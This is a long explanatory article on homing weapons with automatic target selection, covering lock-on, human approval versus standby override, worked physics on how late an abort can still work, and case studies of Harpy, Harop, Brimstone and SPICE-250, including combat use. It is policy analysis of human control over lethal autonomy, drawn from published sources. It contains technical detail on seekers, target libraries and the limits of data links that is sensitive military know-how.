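# Homing weapons in automatic mode and the human who can still stop them

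## How a homing weapon reaches its target, and what a person on standby can do

A homing munition is a missile, bomb or drone that steers itself to a target using its own sensor. The idea dates from the Second World War. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) begins its history with a German torpedo, the Zaunkönig (Wren), which ran straight for 400 metres after launch and then activated two underwater microphones. These picked up the propeller noise of the ship the submarine's crew had chosen, and the torpedo steered towards the sound, correcting the crew's aim.

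Many later weapons have an automatic mode, in which the weapon, or the battery that fires it, goes from detecting a target to attacking it without a further human command. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work (2021) traces such modes to the 1980s, when the US Army introduced its Patriot air-defence system and the US Navy its Aegis system for ships. Both services needed to cope with raids too large for human operators. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems in service or in development by 2015.

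Usually a person at the console, or connected by radio, can still call off the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), described almost all existing autonomous weapons as working under real-time human supervision. How effective that supervision is depends on what the person can perceive and how many seconds remain, and both depend on how the homing attack unfolds.

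### From launch to detonation

Engineers divide a missile's flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases. According to *Guidance and Control*, a US Navy textbook chapter on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the boost phase brings the missile up to flight speed and to a position from which it can either detect the target or receive outside guidance. Midcourse is often the longest phase in both time and distance. During it, the target may still be beyond the range of the seeker, the sensor and processor that will later detect and follow it. Until then the missile can navigate by gyroscopes and accelerometers, which, as the engineering association IEEE explains in *Missile Guidance*, let it estimate its own position without any outside signal. These instruments can't detect the target or its surroundings, so if a bus parks beside a targeted tank after launch, nothing on board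 will register it during this period.

Near the target area the seeker begins to search. An active seeker transmits a radar signal and receives the echo. A passive seeker transmits nothing and picks up whatever the target gives off, such as heat, noise or radio waves. In semi-active homing, a radar or laser outside the missile illuminates the target and the missile follows the reflection, so the attack depends until the end on equipment that someone else controls. According to the FAS chapter, a missile has room only for a small, weak transmitter, which shortens the range at which an active seeker can detect a target. This bears on human control because the seeker detects the target late.

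The processor detects a target by comparing the incoming signal with a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. Work describes the American versions as pattern-matching algorithms with a library of approved targets, and if nothing matches, the weapon does not attack. If something does match, the seeker locks on and the weapon steers only by that object from then on. A lock establishes only that a signal fits a description, so a decoy or a civilian object with a similar signature can produce a lock as firm as a genuine target does.

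In the final approach, the missile has to make its last corrections within what the FAS chapter calls "constantly decreasing available flight time". Yanushevsky, in *Testing Guidance Laws Performance*, puts the start of this phase between tens of seconds and a few seconds before interception, depending on the weapon and the mission. The warhead then detonates, and some weapons also automate the timing of the detonation.

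### Who chose the object

If the seeker locks on to the wrong thing, whether anyone has a fair chance to notice depends largely on when it locks on.

With lock-on before launch, the seeker tracks a particular object while the weapon is still on its rail or under the wing. A person has chosen that object from a camera picture or a radar track, and can check the choice for as long as the tactical situation allows. The person can still hold fire without a radio link or a manoeuvre. With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds its object in flight. This term covers two very different cases. The person may have chosen a particular ship or aircraft and sent the missile towards it, or may have chosen only an area and a target profile.

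Scharre and Horowitz describe an air-to-air missile fired beyond visual range. The pilot has no image of the other aircraft and decides to attack based on computer-processed data: a radar track, the aircraft's height and speed, and its identification transponder's reply or lack of one. The missile flies to a point in space and activates its seeker, which has no data about that individual aircraft and accepts anything that meets its parameters. The pilot therefore times and aims the shot so that only the intended aircraft should be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that a person has selected the target, and they are right in the ordinary case. But only the pilot's tactics ensure that the missile homes in on that target, and they no longer ensure it if another aircraft flies into the field of view during the missile's flight.

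Endurance makes the larger difference, because a weapon that can stay in the air long enough can find a radar without being aimed at one. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that home on enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and a speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and will probably hit nothing unless somebody fires it at a known radar. The Israeli Harpy, a small propeller-driven drone, covers up to 500 kilometres at 185 km/h, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. It doesn't need a more sophisticated seeker than the HARM's to do this.

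The term "lock-on after launch" reveals little by itself about the human role in an attack, as the American Hellfire missile shows. According to the US Army helicopter manual *TM 1-1520-238-10*, the laser-guided Hellfire's two launch modes differ only in whether the crew fires the laser designator before or after the missile leaves. In both modes, a person chooses the target by pointing the laser at it. The Longbow version, however, uses a millimetre-wave radar instead of a laser seeker and needs no guidance after launch, according to CSIS's *AGM-114 Hellfire*. Lockheed Martin, the maker, states in its *HELLFIRE Media Kit* that the current laser version can automatically reacquire a target after low cloud has broken the track. Reacquisition gives a person watching another chance to check that the missile is still tracking the same object.

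A weapon aimed at a group is a harder case. Work describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that glides to a cluster of vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, or "skeets", each of which uses its own laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle. The US Defense Department classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. But if target selection means settling which individual object will be attacked, the skeets select the targets. Work more or less concedes this when he writes that American forces long ago delegated selection and engagement at the end of the sequence to weapons. He holds that the human decision about the group is enough, which is a moral and legal claim that cannot be established by describing how the weapon works.

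In a study with the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) warned that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Launching a weapon at an area and a target profile increases all three distances, because the attack comes later, at a place the user does not know in advance, against an object that nobody has looked at.

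### Approval and standby override

There are two basic ways to keep a person involved once a machine has proposed a target. Under approval, the attack goes ahead only if a person says yes. Under a standby override, also called a veto, it goes ahead unless a person stops it. If something such as distraction, doubt, a jammed radio or a slow screen keeps the person from acting, the target is attacked under an override but not under approval.

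The literature mostly discusses this in the language of loops. Scharre and Horowitz describe a machine with a human "in the loop" as one that stops and waits for human input before it continues. A human "on the loop" monitors a machine that acts by itself and can intervene if it goes wrong, and a human "out of the loop" cannot intervene. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, offers a finer scale with five levels. At level 1 a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack, and at level 2 a person chooses from a list that a program supplies. The remaining levels correspond roughly to the loop phrases:

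| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Loop phrase | Sharkey's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No attack | In the loop | 3 |
| Standby override | The attack goes ahead | On the loop | 4 |
| No human part after activation | The attack goes ahead | Out of the loop | 5 |

Phrases like "in the loop" can mislead. When Scharre and Horowitz turn from machines in general to weapons, they count a weapon as "in the loop" if a person decided which target it should engage. A missile that nobody can recall after launch meets that definition, although it never pauses for human input. A reader who hears that a weapon has a human in the loop may well assume that someone can still stop it, which may not be true. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), similarly objects that "in the loop" could mean no more than pressing a button to start an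 attack, or programming a weapon for a mission. Peter Asaro, in a 2019 statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, described all such phrases as explanations that are too simple.

The term "on the loop" also has a gap. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions on which an on-the-loop weapon acts under an operator who can override it, while an out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input or interaction. An operator whose override arrives two seconds late fits neither definition, because they interact with the weapon but cannot override it in time. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge this problem for air defence, where the crew may be unable to prevent a first wrong engagement but can still protect other aircraft by shutting the system down before the next.

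Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects both approval and veto. He objects to approval because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes and stop looking for evidence against it. He objects to a veto with a short time limit because time pressure makes that bias worse, and because attacking by default undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. The objection to a veto is stronger, since both arrangements fail when the person is careless or too trusting, but a veto also fails when the person is careful but slow. Of the two, approval is better wherever there is time for it.

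Work argues that there is often no time to approve or abort an attack. The CBU-105's skeets attack within seconds of release, and supervising each attack would take 40 operators, one per skeet. He thinks a blanket rule requiring supervision at every step would be unrealistic and might push commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. The staffing argument is convincing, but it means that no standby override exists for those seconds, so human control depends entirely on the decision to release. A government can defend that decision openly, but not while claiming that the skeets are under continuous human control.

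### The time test

Whether an override can work in a particular attack is partly arithmetic. The person has to notice the error and decide to act, the command has to travel to the weapon, and the weapon has to carry it out. All of that must fit into the time before impact:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to carry out < time to impact*

At constant speed, the time to impact is the distance to the target divided by the speed. The time to carry out an abort depends on the method. An abort can divert the weapon, disarm it or destroy it. Diversion is the easiest to calculate. If a missile accelerates sideways at a steady rate *a* for a time *t*, its impact point shifts by a distance *d*:

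*d = ½at²*

A hypothetical missile flies at 300 metres per second and is 3 kilometres from its target, so it will arrive in 10 seconds. To spare the people at the target, it must come down 40 metres away, and it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. The formula gives 40 = ½ × 20 × *t*², so the diversion takes 2 seconds. That leaves 8 seconds for the person to act and the link to carry the command. If the command arrives later, when the missile is less than 600 metres from the target, it still diverts the missile, but by less than the required 40 metres.

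Because the time enters as a square, the effect of an abort collapses quickly near the end:

| Diversion begins | Shift of the impact point at 20 m/s² |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds before impact | 160 m |
| 3 seconds | 90 m |
| 2 seconds | 40 m |
| 1 second | 10 m |
| Half a second | 2.5 m |

Diverting a weapon by 10 metres may save a house from a very small warhead but makes little difference with a large one. Diversion also helps only if the missile can land somewhere safer, and moving the impact 40 metres from a lorry to a school would not achieve that. The ICRC points out that interrupting an autonomous machine immediately can sometimes be more dangerous than waiting, since an aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air.

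Speed matters less than one might expect. A drone flying at 20 metres per second has the same 10 seconds to impact when it is only 200 metres away. Its operator, however, is better off in two respects. With the same camera, an object at 200 metres appears fifteen times as large as it does at 3 kilometres, so the operator has a far better chance of telling a tractor from a gun. And a slow aircraft turns tightly: at 20 metres per second squared, this drone would swing through more than a right angle in 2 seconds, whereas the missile in the example would have bent its path by less than eight degrees. (The simple formula holds for the missile because its deflection is so small. It would not describe the drone's turn.)

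The time left to intervene runs from the moment the error becomes visible to the last moment at which an abort still works. The most common mistake is to count from launch. A HARM is in the air for minutes and some cruise missiles for hours, but a supervisor cannot use that time while there is nothing to look at. If the missile in the example shows its operator a recognisable picture only from 1.5 kilometres, 5 seconds remain until impact, and 3 of them are available for the person and the link. Lock-on after launch leaves even less time, because a wrong lock cannot be visible before it has happened, and on Yanushevsky's figures homing itself may begin only a few seconds before impact.

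Supervisors of automatic systems in other industries have more time. The National Academies note in a review of supervisory control that in a power station or a chemical plant, many minutes or hours may pass before the system has fully responded to an operator's action. Having a person watch an automatic process and step in when it goes wrong has a fairly good record there, but that doesn't show it can work when the person has only 8 seconds, or 3.

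### Sight, time, link, and the person

According to the ICRC, a person on the loop can control an autonomous system only if they have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control for doing so. These requirements correspond to three of the four questions to ask about any standby override, whether on a missile battery or a small drone.

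Whether a supervisor can see an error depends on the information available, which may be a live picture from the weapon's nose, a symbol on a radar display, or nothing after launch. A picture of the weapon's progress is of limited use without a view of its surroundings. Sharkey wants an operator to have full awareness of the target area and to be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, such as a target that is no longer legitimate. He presents this as a condition of meaningful human control, the disputed standard under which people must have enough information, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Few homing weapons could meet this condition during their last seconds of flight.

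Whether the operator has time to intervene depends on the inequality above, and designers can influence both sides of it by making the seeker lock earlier or the weapon approach more slowly. The ICRC suggests a safeguard that would always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene or authorise the attack before the system starts it. That would be a substantial gain, but it would remove much of the reason for having an automatic mode against incoming missiles, which is to cope with the shortage of time.

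A person can stop a distant weapon only through a data link, which carries pictures back and commands out. Some missiles have one, but many do not. The crew of an air-defence battery can switch off the equipment beside them by hand, yet may have no way to recall a missile that has left the launcher. Work recounts how the Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon meant to hunt for missile launchers across 62 square miles, then declined to field it because it might hit the wrong target. He writes that a data link could have addressed this worry but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. An enemy can jam a link, and under a standby override the attack then proceeds unless the designers have built in a fail-safe that makes the weapon abort by itself.

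Finally, stopping the attack depends on whether the person on standby is authorised and ready to do it. An operator who must first ask a superior loses part of the 8 seconds, and one who expects a reprimand for wasting an expensive missile may hesitate until the time runs out. Readiness is harder to ensure than authority because a person on standby mostly waits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, *Automation*, warns designers that users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that reducing their active involvement may slow their response in an emergency. It therefore requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation. A weapon in automatic mode performs most of those tasks itself, which leaves the operator with little to do but still needing to react within seconds.

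## Harpy and Harop: the same idea with and without an operator

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that can search for hours for a radar nobody has located, is a standard example of a weapon that selects its own target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing it in the 1980s, and some analysts call it the first loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles an area in search of a target, then dives into it and explodes. IAI later built the Harop, which uses similar launch canisters and ground stations but carries a camera and a data link that let an operator choose the target and call off the dive.

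In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) collected what makers, defence ministries and the press had published about 24 loitering munitions, including Harpy and Harop. They did not observe or use any of the weapons, and they warn that an advertised function may never have been fielded. Most of the technical details below are therefore claims by their manufacturer, IAI.

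### From launch to dive without an operator

A Harpy weighs 114 kilograms and launches from a canister on a truck. It flies by itself to an area its crew has programmed and circles there. IAI lists its endurance as nine hours, more than three times the minimum Scharre and Horowitz calculated in 2015. The crew does not need to know where a radar is, or whether there is one.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the Harpy's seeker searches for radar emissions, and the weapon compares each signal with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives on the source. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon breaks off the attack and goes back to circling.

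The work divides as follows:

| People settle before launch | The weapon settles in flight |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of radar are military targets | Which signals are present in the area |
| Which signatures go into the library | Whether a signal matches one of them |
| How close a match must be | Whether this match is close enough |
| Where the weapon circles, and from when | Which individual radar it attacks, at what place and time |
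| That it breaks off if the signal stops | Whether the signal has stopped |

The duration belongs partly in the left-hand column because the crew, by choosing when to launch, chooses the period in which an attack can happen. That period may, however, last until the fuel runs out.

Like the CBU-105's submunitions, the Harpy selects the individual object it attacks. Its role is narrow, but it also determines where and when the attack happens, and bystanders' safety depends on both. Lawyers dispute whether a machine may verify a target at all, but the Harpy has a more basic limitation because its only sensor is a radio receiver.

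The Harpy may not always have worked alone, since IAI at some point developed a data link through which a person could designate its target remotely. Bode and Watts (2023) write in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies the catalogue, that it is unclear whether anyone has ever fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. IAI nevertheless advertises the weapon as fully autonomous and "fire and forget", and in that form it offers no standby override. The crew gets no picture from the weapon, so they have no basis for stopping the attack, however much time remains.

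### What the abort rule catches

The Harpy's only safeguard in flight is that it breaks off its attack when the radar goes silent. This is partly a necessity, because a passive seeker cannot steer without a signal. But it also prevents the weapon from carrying on to the radar's last known position, where it might hit whatever had since arrived.

Under this rule, only the enemy radar crew can stop the attack, by switching off their radar. Air-defence crews do this deliberately to survive, so the abort is as much a weakness as a protection for the attacker. An IAI manager described a later model, the Mini Harpy, as a weapon against targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time.

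Someone who doesn't know that a weapon is overhead has no reason to switch off a radar. The staff of a civilian air-traffic radar will keep it running because aircraft depend on it, and if its signal is close enough to one in the Harpy's library, the Harpy will hit it. Requiring a closer match would make this less likely, but the Harpy would also fail to recognise some hostile radars whose signals differ slightly from the recorded ones.

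A stricter match does not protect civilians beside a radar that really is hostile, because a military radar next to a block of flats can transmit exactly the same signal as one on an empty hill. If the radar stays on, the attack goes ahead. The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. As the Lieber Institute post explains, nobody can assess either the harm or the advantage without knowing the nature, location and surroundings of the actual target. A Harpy crew could only try to assess them in advance, for every spot in the area where a radar might turn up over the next nine hours. That may be realistic over open sea, but it is close to guesswork over a district with villages in it, where a radar on a lorry can move after launch.

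The rule also fails when a target's status changes. If the attacker's own troops capture the radar and leave it running, its signature still matches the library.

IAI gave a later version, the Harpy NG, another preset rule. If the weapon cannot find the target its operator designated, it can either attack a secondary target or ditch in a preselected area. Ditching is the safer default if the crew has chosen an empty area. Attacking a secondary target raises all the problems above again.

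### Harop: a choice, then a dive

IAI reportedly began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it publicly in 2009. It weighs 135 kilograms, slightly more than the Harpy. IAI gives both weapons a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours.

The attack starts the same way, with an automatic flight to a holding area. An operator then directs one of the circling Harops to the target area, studies the video from its daylight or infrared camera, and selects a target in the picture. The Harop then tracks the target and dives on it by itself. IAI advertises a function for calling off the attack.

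In a Harop attack, the operator therefore approves the strike by selecting a target and can still override it during the dive. The approval probably provides most of the protection. While the Harop has hours of endurance left, an operator who is unsure about the people near a radar can keep it circling and look again. The override is needed only for what changes, or what the operator first notices, during the dive.

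How late it still works is not public. Watts and Bode record no time or distance for the Harop's abort. For the Mini Harpy, which has both a radar seeker and a camera, IAI claims that the operator keeps control "up to the last moment". No aircraft can turn away at the literal last moment, and the mechanics of a dive give some idea of the real limit. If a drone flies at speed *v* and turns with a steady acceleration *a*, it follows an arc of radius *r*, and levelling out from a dive at an angle *θ* costs it a height *h*:

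*r = v²/a*

*h = r(1 − cos θ)*

A hypothetical drone that dives at 100 metres per second and can turn with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared has a turning radius of 500 metres. From a 45-degree dive it needs about 146 metres of height to level out, so it must start pulling up about 2 seconds before impact. From a vertical dive it needs the full 500 metres, or 5 seconds. A drone that only has to miss the target can turn later, but it still hits the ground nearby.

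The link may fail before the turning circle matters. A radio signal that runs directly between a ground station and a drone reaches roughly as far as the horizon, which moves closer as the drone descends. Over flat ground the maximum distance *d* in kilometres follows from the heights of the two antennas in metres:

*d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)*

With the operator's antenna on a 10-metre mast and the same drone in a 45-degree dive, the figures are:

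| Distance from operator to target | Height at which the direct link breaks | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 80 m | 1 second |
| 100 km | 450 m | 6 seconds |
| 200 km | 2,060 m | 29 seconds |

At the full range that IAI advertises, an operator without a relay would lose contact with the Harop almost half a minute before it struck. Relaying the signal through an aircraft or satellite would prevent this, while hills would break contact even sooner. The material Watts and Bode collected doesn't explain how the Harop's link behaves in the dive, or whether the weapon continues its attack or breaks off if the link fails.

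As the weapon dives, the operator sees the target in more detail but loses sight of its surroundings, including anyone walking towards it. A camera with a fixed 10-degree field of view covers a strip about 525 metres wide from 3 kilometres away, but only 52 metres wide from 300 metres away. A second aircraft watching from above could keep the surroundings in view. German forces evaluated the Harop combined with a surveillance drone, and tests had taken place by the end of 2011, but Germany did not buy the combination.

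Experts also disagree about whether the Harop always needs its operator. IAI describes it as camera-guided with a human in the loop, while some analysts say it homes in on radars by itself. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists both Harpy and Harop as similar to Phalanx, the American naval gun that goes from search to firing without operator input. Bode and Watts suggest that the Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment, although its users currently keep an operator involved. This seems the most cautious reading. If it is right, the operator's role could depend on a setting or an order, which an outsider cannot check by examining the airframe.

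### What makers publish about aborts

According to Bode and Watts, makers or other sources say that more than half of the 24 weapons in the catalogue have an operator abort. Of the eleven weapons in the catalogue's anti-radar and anti-armour sections, five have an advertised operator abort. Two, the Harpy and a similar Taiwanese drone called Chien Hsiang, have only an automatic abort when a radar goes silent. Bode and Watts record no abort function for the other four, which may mean that the weapon has none or that nobody has published it.

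The makers of the five give very little detail about how late the function works:

| Weapon | Maker | Published limit on the operator's abort |
|---|---|---|
| Harop | IAI, Israel | None given |
| Fire Shadow | MBDA, United Kingdom | "At the last moment" |
| Hero-120 | UVision, Israel | None given |
| SkyStriker | Elbit Systems, Israel | Two seconds before impact |
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment, United States | "At any time" |

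Only Elbit gives a figure, and its two seconds is plausible because the hypothetical drone above needs about that long to pull out of a 45-degree dive. But Elbit doesn't specify the speed or angle of the dive, or whether the two seconds start when the operator presses the button or when the command reaches the drone. If an operator takes two seconds to recognise a problem and press the button, the problem has to be visible at least four seconds before impact.

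Claims that an operator can abort an attack are also easier to find than tests of that ability. In 2007, MBDA promoted the Fire Shadow as a weapon that an operator could divert if non-combatants suddenly appeared near the target. When the company reported on a demonstration in May 2011, it announced that the operator had selected and successfully engaged a target, which tested the weapon's ability to hit a target, not the operator's ability to divert it. The British Army decided against trying the weapon in Afghanistan because it was not mature enough, and the Ministry of Defence later cancelled the programme at a loss of £95 million.

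Makers can also change how they describe a weapon. The Turkish company STM once advertised its Kargu-2, a small attack drone with onboard image recognition, as having both autonomous and manual modes. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya might have used it to attack without human supervision. STM denied this, and in later material it describes every strike as under an operator's complete control. The new description doesn't show whether STM also changed the drone.

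UVision states that a Hero-120 can return to circling after an aborted attack, attack again, or fly to a recovery area. This would make operators more willing to abort, because they would lose a few minutes rather than the weapon and have less reason to fear a reprimand for wasting it.

Bode and Watts ask governments to release more technical detail about operators' training and their control over individual attacks. The most useful facts about aborts would be the last moment at which one works at a stated speed and dive angle, the delay in the link, what the weapon does when the link fails, and the results of trials in which an operator tried to stop a dive. A government could publish most of these without revealing how to defeat the weapon, though it might reasonably withhold what happens under jamming.

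### Combat use and the evidence for it

Watts and Bode's entry for the Harpy names five countries as users (Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey) but records no attack in combat. The Harop's record up to early 2023 comes mainly from the fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia.

The Harop may have first been used in combat in 2016. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry told the Russian agency RIA Novosti that Azerbaijan had used one against a bus carrying military volunteers, killing seven of them. This is one side's claim about the other. If it is correct, it illustrates a drawback of adding a camera, because a bus transmits no radar signal and a Harpy could not have homed on it. The camera lets the Harop's operator spare a radar that has civilians beside it, but also attack vehicles, buildings and people that a Harpy's seeker would never detect. IAI presents the Harop as suitable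 for urban areas, but Bode and Watts warn that the complex surroundings there make the results of such weapons harder to predict.

There is more material on the war of 27 September to 10 November 2020. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani foreign-policy adviser, called the Harop very effective, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted videos of its strikes every day. Footage from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying a radar that belonged to an Armenian S-300 air-defence system. The analyst Joël Postma writes that Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences, and that when the radars began tracking them, Harops picked up the signals and dived. If that account is accurate, the Harop was homing on radar emissions, which fits poorly with IAI's description of a camera-guided weapon. Operators could instead have used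 the signals to find the radars and then selected them on video.

Independent analysts have used published images to confirm many Armenian losses, including tanks, artillery and radars, but they usually cannot tell which loitering munition caused a particular loss. SIPRI estimates that Azerbaijan had bought about 50 Harops, as well as 80 Orbiter 1Ks (another Israeli type) and 100 SkyStrikers. The images are better evidence that a radar was destroyed than of how anyone selected it as a target. They are even weaker evidence about aborted attacks, because a government that publishes its successes has little reason to release footage of a dive that an operator called off when a person came into view.

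## Brimstone and SPICE-250: choosing the automatic mode before release

The makers of Brimstone and SPICE-250 openly describe automatic target finding as a setting, whereas outsiders can't tell whether a Harop needs its operator or has one only because orders require it. Brimstone, a British missile of about 50 kilograms made by MBDA, can follow a crew's laser or search an area for vehicles with its own radar. SPICE-250, a glide bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, can recognise a type of target in its camera picture and home in on it, with or without a person taking part. In both cases, people make the main decisions before the weapon leaves the aircraft. One view, close to Work's defence of the CBU-105, is that those decisions are all the human control an attack needs.

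### A missile that needed nobody after release

The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted Brimstone for a war against massed Soviet armour. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, it asked for a missile that fast jets could carry and that would find tanks by itself, so that nobody had to hold a laser on the target until impact. Holding the laser keeps a crew within reach of the enemy's air defences. The specialist website Think Defence attributes Brimstone's selection over its rivals in 1996 to the survival of aircraft and crews, who could fire from a distance and turn away at once. The missile entered service in March 2005, well over a decade after the Warsaw Pact dissolved.

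Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland, weapons leader of an RAF Tornado squadron, described what a crew sets before launch. The entries that Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, listed work as follows:

| Entry | Effect |
|---|---|
| Target position | Tells the missile where to fly |
| Start-search distance | Keeps the radar from searching before this point, so the missile can pass over friendly troops |
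| Stop-search distance | Ends the search before the missile leaves the permitted area |
| Self-destruct distance | Destroys a missile that has found nothing by this point |
| Attack mode | Divides the targets among several missiles |

The missile flies to the start of the search area on autopilot, then switches on its radar and sweeps the beam over the ground ahead. The beam is only 1 degree wide, so at a distance of 1 kilometre it covers a strip about 17 metres across. According to Think Defence, the missile's target library lets it tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, reject anything outside its defined parameters, and choose the best point of impact for the type of vehicle. Mulholland didn't list vehicle type among the crew's entries, so the limit on vehicle type may be in software that somebody else wrote before the mission.

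If nothing matches, the missile destroys itself at the preset distance. This is a better default than the Harpy's, which is to keep searching for hours, because it ends the danger within seconds and at a place the crew can work out beforehand. But it protects people only when the missile finds no match, and no setting in the table stops the attack once the seeker has accepted the wrong vehicle.

The attack modes may leave the crew little choice over which individual target each missile hits. In a point attack, one or more missiles search the same area. In an area attack, the crew fires between 3 and 12 missiles, and each works out its own search area from the target position and its place in the firing order. In a column attack, each missile is assigned a position in the line rather than a particular vehicle. If the crew assigns a missile to the third valid target and the lead tank turns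 off the road during the flight, the third valid target is now a different vehicle.

Mulholland reported that the RAF fired 22 missiles in trials during 2005 and that 21 hit. Think Defence gives 30 hits out of 31 for tests in California that October. Either result is impressive for a missile that had to find its own target, but neither measures how often the seeker ignored a civilian vehicle, which British commanders had to worry about in Iraq and Afghanistan.

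### Why the RAF added a laser

FlightGlobal (2008) reported that Brimstone had been a problem for military planners since it entered service, because of its radar seeker and fire-and-forget use. In 2011 it called the original seeker "incompatible with the rules of engagement established for current conflicts" (FlightGlobal, 2011). Accounts of what those rules required differ. FlightGlobal refers to positive identification of targets, which a crew could complete before firing, while Defense Media Network writes that a person had to watch the engagement until impact. No fire-and-forget weapon could meet this much stricter requirement, however good its target recognition.

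The radar was also poor at distinguishing insurgents' vehicles from civilian ones. Defense Media Network explains that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. This doesn't contradict the claim that the radar can tell a tank from a truck. Against a Soviet tank division, a vehicle's type was enough to identify it as a military target. But whether a pickup is a lawful target depends on who is in it and what they are doing, which a sharper radar image of the vehicle wouldn't show.

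The Ministry of Defence therefore paid MBDA to add a laser seeker, which gave a human a role in the attack. The contract dates from August 2007, and the converted missile, called Dual Mode Brimstone, entered service in December 2008. According to a parliamentary answer quoted by Think Defence, the conversion cost about £10 million to develop, less than 3 per cent of the £370 million spent on the original missile.

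MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists three modes. In the first, the missile follows the laser alone, which suits fixed targets that return little or no radar echo. In the second, it uses laser and radar together against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The third is the old fire-and-forget mode, for attacking several targets at once. An earlier brochure, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), advertises the operator's involvement as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The missile can work with or without that involvement, and the rules for a particular war determine which way a crew may use it.

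### The salvo near Sebha

Crews first used the automatic mode in combat in Libya, on 15 September 2011, when RAF Tornados attacked a large concentration of Gaddafi's armoured vehicles that NATO had located near Sebha. In the UK government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), Major General Nick Pope said that crews in Libya and Afghanistan had until then fired Brimstones one at a time with laser guidance. This time they fired "some two-dozen" in a salvo, with each missile's radar guiding it to a separate target. Think Defence quotes a more exact account, without naming its source, in which two aircraft fired 22 missiles, 12 of them in a single salvo.

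Pope reported that observers had seen seven or eight vehicles on fire and that the missiles had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others. Even the most favourable figures, 22 missiles fired and 8 vehicles burning, leave 14 missiles unmatched to a burning vehicle. Some of the 14 may have hit vehicles that didn't catch fire, since the warhead is small. Others may have hit vehicles that had already been struck, because the software that spreads a salvo over its targets only reduces the chance of double hits, according to Army Technology. Others may have found no target and destroyed themselves. Pope said that damage assessment was continuing, and his figures don't show how many vehicles were in the group or whether all of them were military.

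MBDA's success rate of more than 98 per cent covers the dual-mode missile in Afghanistan and Libya. According to Pope, crews there had fired every shot singly and by laser until that morning, so the figure can't be read as the success rate of the automatic mode.

The account that Think Defence quotes also describes the Sebha missiles as the older, radar-only version. If so, the automatic mode was chosen when ground staff loaded the aircraft, before the crews took off. A crew that found the vehicles parked among houses could only have held fire or used another weapon. On the newer missiles, the crew can select the mode in the air after looking at the scene, which gives them more control even though the radar seeker is the same.

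Sebha was nevertheless about as suitable a place for the automatic mode as the war offered. Suppose that every civilian vehicle in the search area has a small chance *p* of passing as an armoured one. With *n* such vehicles present, the chance *P* that at least one would match is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 2 per cent, a single lorry on a desert track gives a chance of 2 per cent, and fifty vehicles in a town give 64 per cent, even though the seeker is equally good in both places. These figures are invented, and the formula treats each vehicle's chance as independent. The crew controls *n* by choosing where the search starts and stops, but only to the extent that somebody knows what is on the ground there.

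### SPICE-250 and learned target types

SPICE-250 has a 75-kilogram warhead and glides up to 100 kilometres. Its older way of finding a target is scene matching, which compares the live picture from the weapon's seeker with reference data stored for the mission (Hughes, *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability*). This works for a building but not for a lorry, which can move after the data is prepared. In June 2019 Rafael therefore announced automatic target recognition, which looks for a type of object anywhere in the picture.

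Engineers prepare the recognition software from three-dimensional models of the target type, using deep learning, in which a program learns distinguishing features from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Rafael manager Gideon Weiss said that recognition becomes more robust the better the data represent the real target. A pilot who selects a target type therefore relies on examples that someone else collected. Sari, whose legal study uses SPICE-250 as a model, adds that the weapon classifies objects by learned features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. A Harpy homes in on the hostile emission itself, whereas camera-based recognition relies on an object's shape to identify it as, for example, a rocket launcher.

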